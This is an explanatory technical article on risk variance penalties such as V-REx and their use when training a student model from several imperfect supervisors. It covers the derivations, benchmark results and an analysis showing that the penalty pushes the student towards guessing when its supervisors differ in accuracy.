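# Risk variance penalties and extrapolating beyond the best available supervisor

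## Imperfect supervisors and what it means to exceed the best of them

A risk variance penalty is a term in the training objective of a machine-learning model that learns from several sources of data. It grows with the spread of the model's average losses across those sources, so it pushes the model to perform about equally well, or equally badly, on all of them. The penalty comes from domain generalization, the study of models that must work on kinds of data absent from their training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposed it, under the name V-REx, to make models robust to shifts more extreme than any between their training sources.

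The sources may also be supervisors, which are people or models whose labels, rankings or outputs are used to train another model, the student. Supervisors may be wrong. If one is more accurate than another, we can extrapolate from the worse one past the better one to try to get a supervisor more accurate than both. We can compute this extrapolation even if no such supervisor exists.

Students learn from fallible supervisors partly because expert labels are expensive and a language model can write labels instead. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model that sorts support messages, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled, with no human labeller. They dropped every example on which a blind second pass gave a different label, but this check could not catch a mistake that both passes made.

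The other reason is the supervisor's limited ability. Developers steer today's assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's responses and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user intended, so the supervisor would be weaker than the student, and no stronger supervisor would be available.

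### Learning the task or copying the supervisor

A student trained this way may learn the task the supervisor was trying to convey, or it may learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a stronger model can pick up a weak supervisor's faults and how it can do better than that supervisor. The researchers wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions in a pirate's voice and took the training answers from Falcon 7B, a weaker model. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in convincing pirate talk but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on such answers, GPT-3.5 answered a simple request for rhymes in pirate talk but gave no rhymes, although the unaltered model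 had no trouble with the request. The researchers then put some of the weak answers into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it write new answers to the training questions. It answered the Billy the Kid question in a pirate's voice and correctly named Paul Newman.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiments that gave the subject its name, weak-to-strong generalization. They replaced the weak human supervisor with a weak model. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for comparison. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the student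 has recovered half the gap.

Students outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, but by very different margins. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once the researchers added a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot responses a human prefers, students usually recovered only about 10%. Progress since then has been uneven. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two of its authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. AI agents searching for new methods reached 0.97 on the same data with small models, but another of the agents' better methods produced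 no improvement beyond noise when the researchers tried it on a production model.

Students in these experiments also copied their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of all items. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared individual mistakes in the task of finding names in text, and found that a student fine-tuned on a language model's labels inherited some kinds of mistake much more than others. When the student missed a name or marked only part of it, the labelling model had erred at the same place about 80% of the time. When the student put a name in the wrong category,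 the share was 55%.

A theoretical result in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains part of this unevenness. The paper studies students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear layer on top of a fixed representation, with squared error as the loss. In the simplest case, where the student takes the closest fit that its representation allows, it inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how good its student will be. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The theorem does not extend to full fine-tuning of a large network, which is not linear in its labels.

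### Environments, risk and true error

In domain generalization, an environment is a source of training data with its own distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For example, photographs of cows on grass could form one environment and photographs of cows on beaches another. When a student learns from several supervisors, each supervisor's labels form an environment, and these environments may share the same inputs and differ only in their labels.

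The risk of a student in environment $e$ is its expected loss against that environment's labels:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the student with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. True error, $r$, is the rate at which the student disagrees with the correct answer. When labels are reliable the two nearly coincide. With an imperfect supervisor they come apart: a student that reproduces every label of a supervisor who errs on 20% of items has zero risk against that supervisor and a true error of 20%, while a student that is always right has a risk of 20% and a true error of zero. Training sees only the risk.

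Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, pools the examples from all environments and minimizes the average loss. It treats a label from a poor supervisor the same as a label from a good one.

A student exceeds its best supervisor if its true error is lower than that of every supervisor on the same items. Li and Cai distinguish this from beating the weighted combination of supervisors that the student trained on and from matching a student trained on correct labels. They prove that none of the three implies another. In the experiments at OpenAI, success meant beating a single supervisor, so there was no choice among several.

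A student must also disagree with its supervisor to exceed it. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that, measured in KL divergence (a standard measure of difference between probability distributions), the student's improvement over its supervisor is at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between the two. Training on the supervisor's labels tends to shrink this divergence, which lowers the limit on improvement.

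### The segment and the line beyond it

Two supervisors' sets of labels can be represented as two points with a straight line through them. The points on the segment between them are mixtures, or convex combinations, which are weighted sums whose weights are nonnegative and add to one. The midpoint, for example, corresponds to choosing a supervisor by coin toss for each item and using that supervisor's label. On the line beyond either point, one of the weights is negative. Affine combinations allow negative weights but still require the weights to add to one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses "extrapolation" for anything outside the region that mixtures can reach, and its companion method to V-REx, called MM-REx, works with affine combinations of risks.

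The weights on the supervisors' answers must add to one so that the weighted sum contains the correct answer exactly once. Each supervisor's answer is the correct answer plus an error. With weights of 3 and −2, the sum is the correct answer plus three times the first supervisor's error minus twice the second's.

Suppose supervisor A gives the wrong answer on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and supervisor B on 30%. Any mixture of their labels has an error rate between 20% and 30%, since it is an average of the two. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a student that reproduces the average of its experts' answer distributions never scores higher than the best expert. On the line from B through A, the error rate keeps falling beyond A.

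| Weight on A | Weight on B | Error rate of the combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | −1 | 10% |
| 3 | −2 | 0% |
| 4 | −3 | −10% |

The quality axis is the line from the worse supervisor, B, through the better one, A. A point beyond A has the form A + γ(A − B), where γ, the extrapolation coefficient, measures how far the point is past A. In this example, the error rate is 20% minus 10 percentage points for each unit of γ, so it reaches zero at γ = 2 and then becomes negative, which is impossible for a real error rate. Negative weights can produce such negative probabilities, and the result is called a quasiprobability distribution. Nobody can collect labels from it by choosing between supervisors, but the student's risk can still be computed because risk is linear in the distribution. At γ = 2, it is 3 times the student's loss on A's labels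 minus 2 times its loss on B's.

The table averages over all the questions, so it does not show which ones each supervisor gets wrong. If both supervisors make the same error on the same questions, every weighting of the two leaves that error unchanged.

### Random and systematic error

Two raters may both be wrong 20% of the time but make different kinds of errors. If one sometimes clicks the wrong button, those errors are random because they don't depend on the input. If the other always prefers the longer of two answers, those errors are systematic because they recur on a recognisable kind of input, namely pairs in which the worse answer is longer.

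The student can remove random errors without any extrapolation. If supervisor A errs at random, the correct answer is still the more frequent label for every kind of question, so a student with enough data that always gives the likeliest answer will be right nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single expert whose mistakes are uniformly random. They also trained one model on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached ratings of about 1500 when they chose their likeliest move instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probability. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed its players' ratings, which the researchers link to less varied data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of a set of facts.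 A student trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80% of the queries correctly. This result depends on the experts erring independently, and Abreu and colleagues concede that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

Systematic errors are harder to remove than random ones, because the student learns them as if they were part of the task. Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds at equal accuracy, using simple classifiers on a set of science questions. The student barely improved on the supervisor when it could simulate the supervisor's errors perfectly, but it became far more accurate than its labels when the researchers flipped the same number at random. They then added random noise to the labels of a supervisor whose errors were easy to simulate. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy but improved no further, because training removed the effect of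 the noise but not the systematic errors.

Khan and Misri report a difference in the same direction. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered their model's accuracy by 3.4 points from 86.9%, and replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4. By subtraction, the model trained with random errors ended a few points above the 80% accuracy of its labels, and the one trained with confusable errors ended about level with its labels. Each figure comes from a single run with synthetic data, and the researchers chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap.

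A supervisor's systematic errors do not always pass to the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a supervisor that relies on misleading cues, such as telling cows from camels partly by whether the background is pasture or desert. In the paper's regression model, a student given enough labels always improves on the supervisor if atypical cases are equally common in the student's data and the supervisor's. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it receives.

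For supervisors A and B, this means that no mixture of their labels can have an error below 20%, but that this limits the student only to the extent that A's errors are systematic and the student learns them. A student that beats A after extrapolation may only have averaged out A's random errors, which ERM on A's labels would also have done. The question is whether training can follow the quality axis from B through A towards a supervisor better than either, and bring the student's true error below what A's labels alone would give. A variance penalty compares the student's risks against A and against B, and it remains to be seen whether this moves the student in the right direction along that axis.

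## The variance penalty, the weights it assigns and its record

V-REx comes from robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst environment it might meet instead of the average one. The worst environment depends on which ones we consider possible. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* starts with mixtures of the training environments, enlarges this set by allowing negative weights, and then replaces the worst case with a penalty on the variance of the risks.

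### From mixtures to negative weights

Suppose a student trains on $m$ environments with risks $R_1, \dots, R_m$ and must do well on every mixture of them. Its risk on the worst mixture is

$$\max_{\lambda_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e \lambda_e = 1}\ \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = \max_e R_e(\theta),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. If the risks are 0.2 and 0.3, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the second environment and has a risk of 0.3. Training to minimize this maximum goes by the name of group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

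MM-REx still requires the weights to add to one, but lets each of them fall as low as $\lambda_{\min}$, a number that the experimenter chooses and may set below zero:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta) = \max_{\lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min},\ \sum_e \lambda_e = 1}\ \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta).$$

The closed form on the right is the largest total an adversary can reach by choosing the weights. The adversary gives the minimum, $\lambda_{\min}$, to every environment except the worst, which gets the remainder, $1 - (m-1)\lambda_{\min}$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is −2 and a student has risks of 0.2 and 0.3 in two environments, the weights are −2 and 3, and the objective is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. A second student with a risk of 0.35 in both environments has an objective of 0.35, so it ranks higher under MM-REx despite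 doing worse in each environment. Group DRO ranks the first student higher because its worst risk is 0.3 rather than 0.35. MM-REx is the same as group DRO when $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, and it requires exactly equal risks as $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity.

Such weights can give negative probabilities to inputs as well as to labels. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of one environment and 40% of another. With weights of 3 and −2, its share of the combination is 3 × 10% − 2 × 40% = −50%. The shares of all inputs still add to 100%, so those of the other inputs add to 150%. On an input with a negative share, the objective improves when the student's loss gets worse.

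Whether this happens depends on how far apart the environments are and how far we extrapolate. The REx paper illustrates this with four environments, where one yes-or-no feature is present in either 40% or 60% of inputs and another in either 10% or 90%. Suppose $\lambda_{\min}$ is −½ and the environment with 60% and 90% is the worst. It then gets a weight of 2.5, and the other three get −½ each. The weighted frequency is 80% for the first feature but an impossible 170% for the second.

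### The weights that V-REx assigns

The researchers found a penalty on the variance of the risks simpler and more stable than MM-REx. The V-REx objective is

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)),$$

where the variance is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean, $\bar R$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The maximization over weights has disappeared from the formula, but we can recover the weights from the gradient, which training follows at each step. The gradient of the variance is

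$$\nabla \mathrm{Var} = \frac{2}{m} \sum_{e=1}^m (R_e - \bar R)\, \nabla R_e,$$

since the terms that involve the gradient of the mean cancel. Adding the gradient of the sum of risks gives

$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^m \left[ 1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e - \bar R) \right] \nabla R_e.$$

The expression in square brackets is the weight on environment $e$. The weights add to $m$, so dividing them by $m$ gives an affine combination of the environments, and each step of V-REx is an ordinary training step on that combination. An environment's weight is negative if its risk lies more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean.

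For two environments with risks of 0.2 and 0.3, the mean is 0.25 and the weights are as follows.

| β | Weight where the risk is 0.2 | Weight where the risk is 0.3 | Weights scaled to add to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 100 | −4 | 6 | −2 and 3 |

Up to $\beta = 20$, V-REx only shifts weight within the range of mixtures. Beyond that it extrapolates, and at $\beta = 100$ its weights match those of MM-REx with a $\lambda_{\min}$ of −2. The negative weight falls on the environment where the student does best, so the step raises the student's loss there. The formula includes no measure of label quality, so the student's risks alone determine which environment receives the negative weight.

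These weights change during training. In MM-REx with two environments, they stay at −2 and 3 until the order of the risks reverses, and then they swap. In V-REx they move gradually towards 1 and 1 as the gap between the risks closes, which the researchers think may explain why V-REx trains more smoothly. With a strong penalty, the weights can be far from 1 even when the gap is small. If $\beta$ is 5,000 and the gap is 0.001, they are −1.5 and 3.5.

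With more than two environments, the two methods also distribute the negative weight differently. If the risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, V-REx with $\beta = 30$ assigns weights of −1, 1 and 3. MM-REx gives the environments with risks of 0.2 and 0.3 the same weight, because it singles out only the one with the highest risk.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that V-REx does not follow from the idea of risk extrapolation, because nothing connects $\beta$ to a particular set of extrapolated environments. They proposed to penalize the standard deviation, $s$, instead of the variance:

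$$R_{\text{RVP}}(\theta) = \bar R(\theta) + \lambda\, s(\theta).$$

This is the highest weighted total of the risks that an adversary can reach if the weights must add to one and stay within a fixed distance of equal weighting, but may be as negative as that distance allows. If we rescale the weights to add to $m$, so that equal weighting gives each environment a weight of 1, the coefficient $\lambda$ is that distance, measured as the root-mean-square deviation of the adversary's weights from 1. The adversary's weight on environment $e$ is $1 + \lambda (R_e - \bar R)/s$.

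When two environments have unequal risks, penalizing the standard deviation with $\lambda = 5$ gives them weights of −4 and 6, however small the gap. V-REx with $\beta = 100$ gives the same weights if the risks are 0.2 and 0.3, but weights of 0 and 2 if they are 0.24 and 0.26. The standard deviation penalty therefore fixes in advance how far the objective extrapolates, although the student's risks still determine the direction. Xie and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to MM-REx. With two environments, the objectives are identical once $\lambda$ matches $\lambda_{\min}$. With more than two, the matching $\lambda$ depends on the student's current risks, so no single value makes the methods agree throughout training.

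### When equal risks identify the right model

The argument for equal risks across environments is that a student relying on an unstable cue, such as the grass behind a cow, will usually have a lower risk where the cue works better. If its risks are equal, it may have stopped using such cues. But a student that is equally bad everywhere also has equal risks, so equality is not valuable in itself.

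The REx paper makes this precise in terms of the causal mechanism of the label, which is the rule that computes the label from its causes and some noise. In a simple example, a quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$Y = wX_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = vY + N_2.$$

The student predicts $Y$ as $aX_1 + bX_2$. If the environments differ only in the variance $\sigma_2^2$ of the noise $N_2$, then only the $b^2\sigma_2^2$ term of the student's squared error changes between them. The risks are therefore equal only if $b$ is zero, which means the student ignores $X_2$. Minimizing the risk then gives $a = w$, the causal mechanism. ERM would put some weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and so carries information about it.

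Two theorems generalize this. Both concern a student with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in all environments. They assume that the inputs include all the causes of $Y$, and that the environments differ through interventions on the inputs that do not change the mechanism of $Y$. They also assume equal inherent noise, meaning that the best possible prediction has the same expected loss for every input.

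The first theorem covers linear models with normally distributed noise and squared-error loss. If the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value, then the student's coefficients must be the causal ones. The proof is by contradiction. If the coefficient on some input were wrong, the student's risk would be a quadratic function of the value at which an intervention fixes that input. A quadratic function takes the same value at most twice, so the three interventions could not all give the same risk.

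The second theorem covers any causal model and any loss that is lowest in expectation only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If the risks are equal under all possible interventions on the inputs, the student's predictions must match the causal mechanism everywhere. If they differed at some input, the student would do worse than the mechanism in the environment where an intervention fixes the inputs at that point. The researchers present this theorem only to explain the principle, because it requires infinitely many environments.

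The assumption of equal noise matters most for imperfect supervisors. Without it, even the causal mechanism would have unequal risks, so the penalty would count against the correct model. The paper reports that REx performs poorly when label noise differs between environments. The theorems also assume exactly equal risks and do not show that V-REx, with a finite penalty and limited data, will find the student they describe.

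### Colored MNIST

Most of the evidence that V-REx can work comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The labels are noisy, so a student that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is either red or green. Green digits carry the label for 5–9 in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but is very misleading at test time.

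Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task for their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a student unless the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The REx paper used their settings and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
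| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Group DRO and MM-REx differ only in whether the weights may be negative, so the 44-point gap between them is the clearest evidence that extrapolation did something mixtures could not. MM-REx and V-REx gave up about 16 points of training accuracy to achieve this. However, the researchers acknowledge that these results came from tuning on the test environment, and in practice nobody has labelled data from the environment to which the student must generalize.

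A student that predicts from colour alone, with the 85% confidence that the pooled data justify, has a log loss of about 0.34 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and 0.51 in the other. By the weight formula, V-REx gives the first environment a negative weight, and so extrapolates, once $\beta$ exceeds about 12. In a later search over settings, the researchers tried penalties between 100 and 1,000,000.

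That search was part of a comparison with IRM on harder versions of the task. The researchers also made the training environments differ in their inputs, by varying the frequency of the two classes, of particular digits or of particular shades of each colour. V-REx outperformed IRM on all three variants. To check whether bad settings explained IRM's results, the researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings for each degree of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with imbalanced classes, 23.7% with imbalanced digits and 2.0% with imbalanced shades. An experimenter without access to the test environment would therefore probably have picked settings that failed even with V-REx.

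The paper's experiments on simulated robots avoided this problem. The controller received a noisy version of the robot's state, along with an exact copy of one or two of the state's values. The researchers multiplied this copy by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test time, so the test environment lay on the line through the two training environments, beyond the second. REx outperformed IRM and ERM on two tasks, averaged over ten runs, with settings tuned on a third task.

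### Results on other data

DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, imposes a stricter rule. In the rule's most common form, experimenters must choose their settings using only data from the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably outperformed ERM under this rule. The REx paper added V-REx to the comparison on the four data sets that required the least computation. Three of them contain ordinary images: VLCS combines four photo collections, PACS combines photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles.

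| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

V-REx and ERM never differ by more than 0.8 points. The Colored MNIST result is an average over three runs, each with a different environment held out, so it is not comparable with the 68.7% above. But the two methods' averages differed by only 0.1 points, whereas V-REx's would have been about 17 points higher if it had kept its advantage of about 50 points on the environment with reversed colours and tied with ERM on the others.

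Later evaluations have not changed this picture much. A table in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares V-REx with ERM, again with settings chosen on the training environments. V-REx scores 78.3% on VLCS, against 77.5% for ERM, and 84.9% on PACS, against 85.5%. The uncertainty for a single held-out environment reaches 1.7 points, so these differences are little evidence that either method is better.

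Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, trained small classifiers on top of a fixed image-recognition network. V-REx scored slightly below ERM on all three image collections, with 62.0% against 62.2% on PACS, 73.6% against 74.3% on VLCS and 55.9% against 56.5% on OfficeHome. On a reduced version of Colored MNIST, with 5,000 images per environment, V-REx reached 24.3% and ERM reached 27.2%, and both figures varied by more than 11 points between random seeds. Behnam and Wang chose their settings by test accuracy, which should have helped V-REx. However, they were also proposing a rival method, which reached 45.2% on Colored MNIST.

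The penalty strengths they list run only from 0.5 to 5. For a student that relies on colour with appropriate confidence, neither environment receives a negative weight until the strength reaches about 12, or about 6 if the objective averages the risks instead of adding them. Their Colored MNIST experiment therefore probably involved little extrapolation. It suggests that shifting weight mildly towards the harder environment does not help, but it does not contradict the earlier success with much stronger penalties.

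Two narrower studies are more favourable. *RMBRec* (2026) trains a recommender system on several kinds of user behaviour, treating each kind as an environment. Of the three penalties it compares for encouraging consistency between environments, the variance of the risks worked best. The comparison ranks the penalties but does not measure how much any of them improves on ordinary training. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, tested REx, IRM and a related method on predicting how much energy a block of material stores when it is stretched. In one task, the stiff parts of the block were 100 and 90 times as stiff as the background in the two training environments, and 75 and 50 times in the test environments, so the student again had to go beyond the training environments in a known direction. Across six tasks, the three methods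 mostly did better than ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues still conclude that the field needs more robust methods, because existing ones do not handle every type of shift.

### Timing and memorisation

Even on Colored MNIST, how well V-REx works depends heavily on when the penalty takes effect. The researchers got the best results by training with a weak penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then raising it sharply. They explain that the student must learn features that predict the label before the penalty can select the stable ones. If the penalty is strong from the beginning, the student can satisfy it by giving the same answer to every input.

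If the penalty comes too late, the student has already begun to memorise its training examples. A large network can fit almost every label in every environment, including the wrong ones, and its risks are then all close to zero and therefore nearly equal. Even with a $\beta$ of 10,000, the weight formula assigns weights of 0.95 and 1.05 to two risks that differ by 0.00001, and these are close to the equal weights of ERM. In one experiment, ERM trained for long enough minimised the V-REx penalty even though its objective did not include the penalty.

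The researchers suggest raising the penalty when the student starts to do worse on held-out training data than on the examples it trains on, because that is a sign of memorisation. This rule needs no data from the test environment, but they developed it by looking at runs on Colored MNIST and say it still needs testing on another task.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that a strong penalty can also prevent memorisation. They randomly replaced some of the labels, with the same probability in every training environment. On Colored MNIST with few wrong labels, ERM did about as well as V-REx and IRM, but its accuracy fell much faster as the share of wrong labels rose. With 25% of the labels wrong and four times the usual amount of training, ERM memorised the wrong labels, while V-REx and IRM with strong penalties largely did not.

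Qiao and Low attribute this to a reversal of the gradient. For IRM, they show that once the student becomes confident enough in a label, the penalty outweighs the ordinary loss and pushes the confidence back down. They report a similar property for V-REx. Complete memorisation would still satisfy the penalty, since all the risks would be zero, but a student under a strong penalty has difficulty reaching it. This fits the finding that the penalty must take effect before memorisation begins.

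Resistance to random errors would be useful with imperfect supervisors, but it did not carry over reliably to real photographs. Qiao and Low measured each method's accuracy on its worst group of images. With 10% of the labels wrong, the outcome depended on how they divided the data into environments. When each environment contained all the groups in different proportions, V-REx beat ERM by 66.6% to 64.6% at recognising birds and by 69.9% to 65.4% at recognising hair colour. When each group formed its own environment, ERM beat V-REx by 61.4% to 59.2% and by 63.1% to 60.2%. On image collections like those in DomainBed, V-REx rarely matched ERM at any level of noise. One explanation Qiao and Low offer is that networks trained on real images usually start from a pretrained model. They need fewer steps to learn the task, so they have less opportunity to memorise wrong labels, and preventing memorisation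 helps less.

### An adversary who chooses the weights

The near-ties with ERM have a theoretical counterpart. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) treats domain generalization as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary then picks the weights on the environments. In a single round, the adversary has only $m$ choices worth considering, one for each environment, even if negative weights are allowed. Each choice gives one environment as much weight as possible, as in the closed form of MM-REx. Because the set of choices is finite with or without negative weights, the single-round game does not show why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation.

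Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore let the game run for many rounds. In each round the learner picks a model, the adversary picks the weights, and the learner's loss is the weighted sum of the risks. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have been best in hindsight. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The risks are strongly convex functions of the model's parameters, so each is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

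If the adversary may use only mixtures, every learner's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$. A learner that applies ERM to all the environments it has seen so far achieves this rate. ERM is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that no method's worst-case regret grows more slowly.

Negative weights make the game much harder computationally. In one construction, the model has a single parameter $x$, and the risks are $x^2$ and $x^4 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. Both are convex with a minimum at zero. With weights of 2 and −1, they combine to give $\tfrac{3}{2}x^2 - x^4$, which rises a little on either side of zero and then falls without limit. Using such combinations, an adversary who sees the learner's choice in each round can make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee slower growth.

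If the adversary must fix all his weights before the game starts, regret can grow more slowly, but achieving this is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would give efficient approximate solutions to a network problem that computer scientists believe has none. The amount of experience required increases less sharply. If we ignore computation time, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and ERM with a random term added to its objective reaches this rate. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 with negative weights.

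These results assume that an adversary picks the direction of extrapolation, so the learner has to prepare for every direction. If we know that supervisor A is better than supervisor B, we can fix the direction in advance, for instance with weights of 3 on A and −2 on B. The student then has a single known objective to minimize, and the finding that ERM is minimax-optimal does not show that ERM is the best way to train the student. However, a fixed negative weight can still turn two bowl-shaped functions into an objective with no lowest point.

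## Why the penalty points towards the worse supervisor

V-REx extrapolates away from the environments where the student's risk is low. But a student can have a high risk against a supervisor either because it has not learned the task or because the supervisor makes many mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish underfitting from noise in the labels, and so can force a model to predict equally badly everywhere. A student that has learned the task perfectly will have its lowest risk against the most accurate supervisor, so V-REx will extrapolate away from that supervisor.

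### Risk against a supervisor who errs at random

Suppose supervisor $k$ gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $e_k$, whatever the question is, and the student gives the wrong answer at a rate $r$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the student's risk against this supervisor is

$$R_k = e_k(1-r) + (1-e_k)\,r = e_k + (1-2e_k)\,r.$$

The first term, $e_k$, is the supervisor's noise floor, which is the risk of a student that is always right. If supervisors A and B answer the same questions and get 20% and 30% of them wrong, the student's risk is $0.2 + 0.6r$ under A and $0.3 + 0.4r$ under B.

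Both risks rise with $r$, so a student that minimizes either of them, or their sum, will be always right. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the model that minimizes it on noisy labels also minimizes it on correct ones. Counting mistakes is noise-tolerant here, and ERM keeps this property. The variance penalty loses it, because the penalty depends on the gap between the risks:

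$$R_B - R_A = 0.1 - 0.2r = 0.1(1-2r).$$

| Student's true error | Risk against A | Risk against B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gap between the risks grows as the student's true error $r$ falls. The risks are equal only at a true error of 50%, where the student is guessing and agrees with each supervisor half the time. The same holds with more than two options. If a question has $K$ options and a supervisor's wrong answers are spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong ones, the gap is $0.1\left(1 - \frac{K}{K-1}r\right)$. With four options, the gap is zero at a true error of 75%, which is again the error rate of guessing.

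A small example in the REx paper has the same structure. It has three kinds of input, and two of the environments differ only in how often the label is "yes" for one of those kinds. The paper explains that extrapolating across these environments leads the model to give "yes" a probability of 50% for that kind of input instead of trying to predict the label. This is sensible if the difference means that the input is an unreliable cue. But when A and B label the same questions with unequal accuracy, the frequency of "yes" differs between them for every kind of question, so the same reasoning leads to a prediction of 50% for all of them.

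### How far V-REx pushes the student

The variance of two risks is the square of half their gap, so the V-REx objective for A and B is

$$R_{\text{V-REx}} = 0.5 + r + 0.0025\,\beta\,(1-2r)^2.$$

Its slope in $r$ is $1 - 0.01\beta(1-2r)$. Up to $\beta = 100$ the slope is never negative for $r$ between 0 and 0.5, so the best student is still always right. Beyond that, the minimum lies where the slope is zero, at

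$$1 - 2r = \frac{100}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1{,}000$, the student that minimizes the objective has a true error of 45%. It scores 0.975, compared with 1.0 for a student that guesses and 3.0 for a student that is always right.

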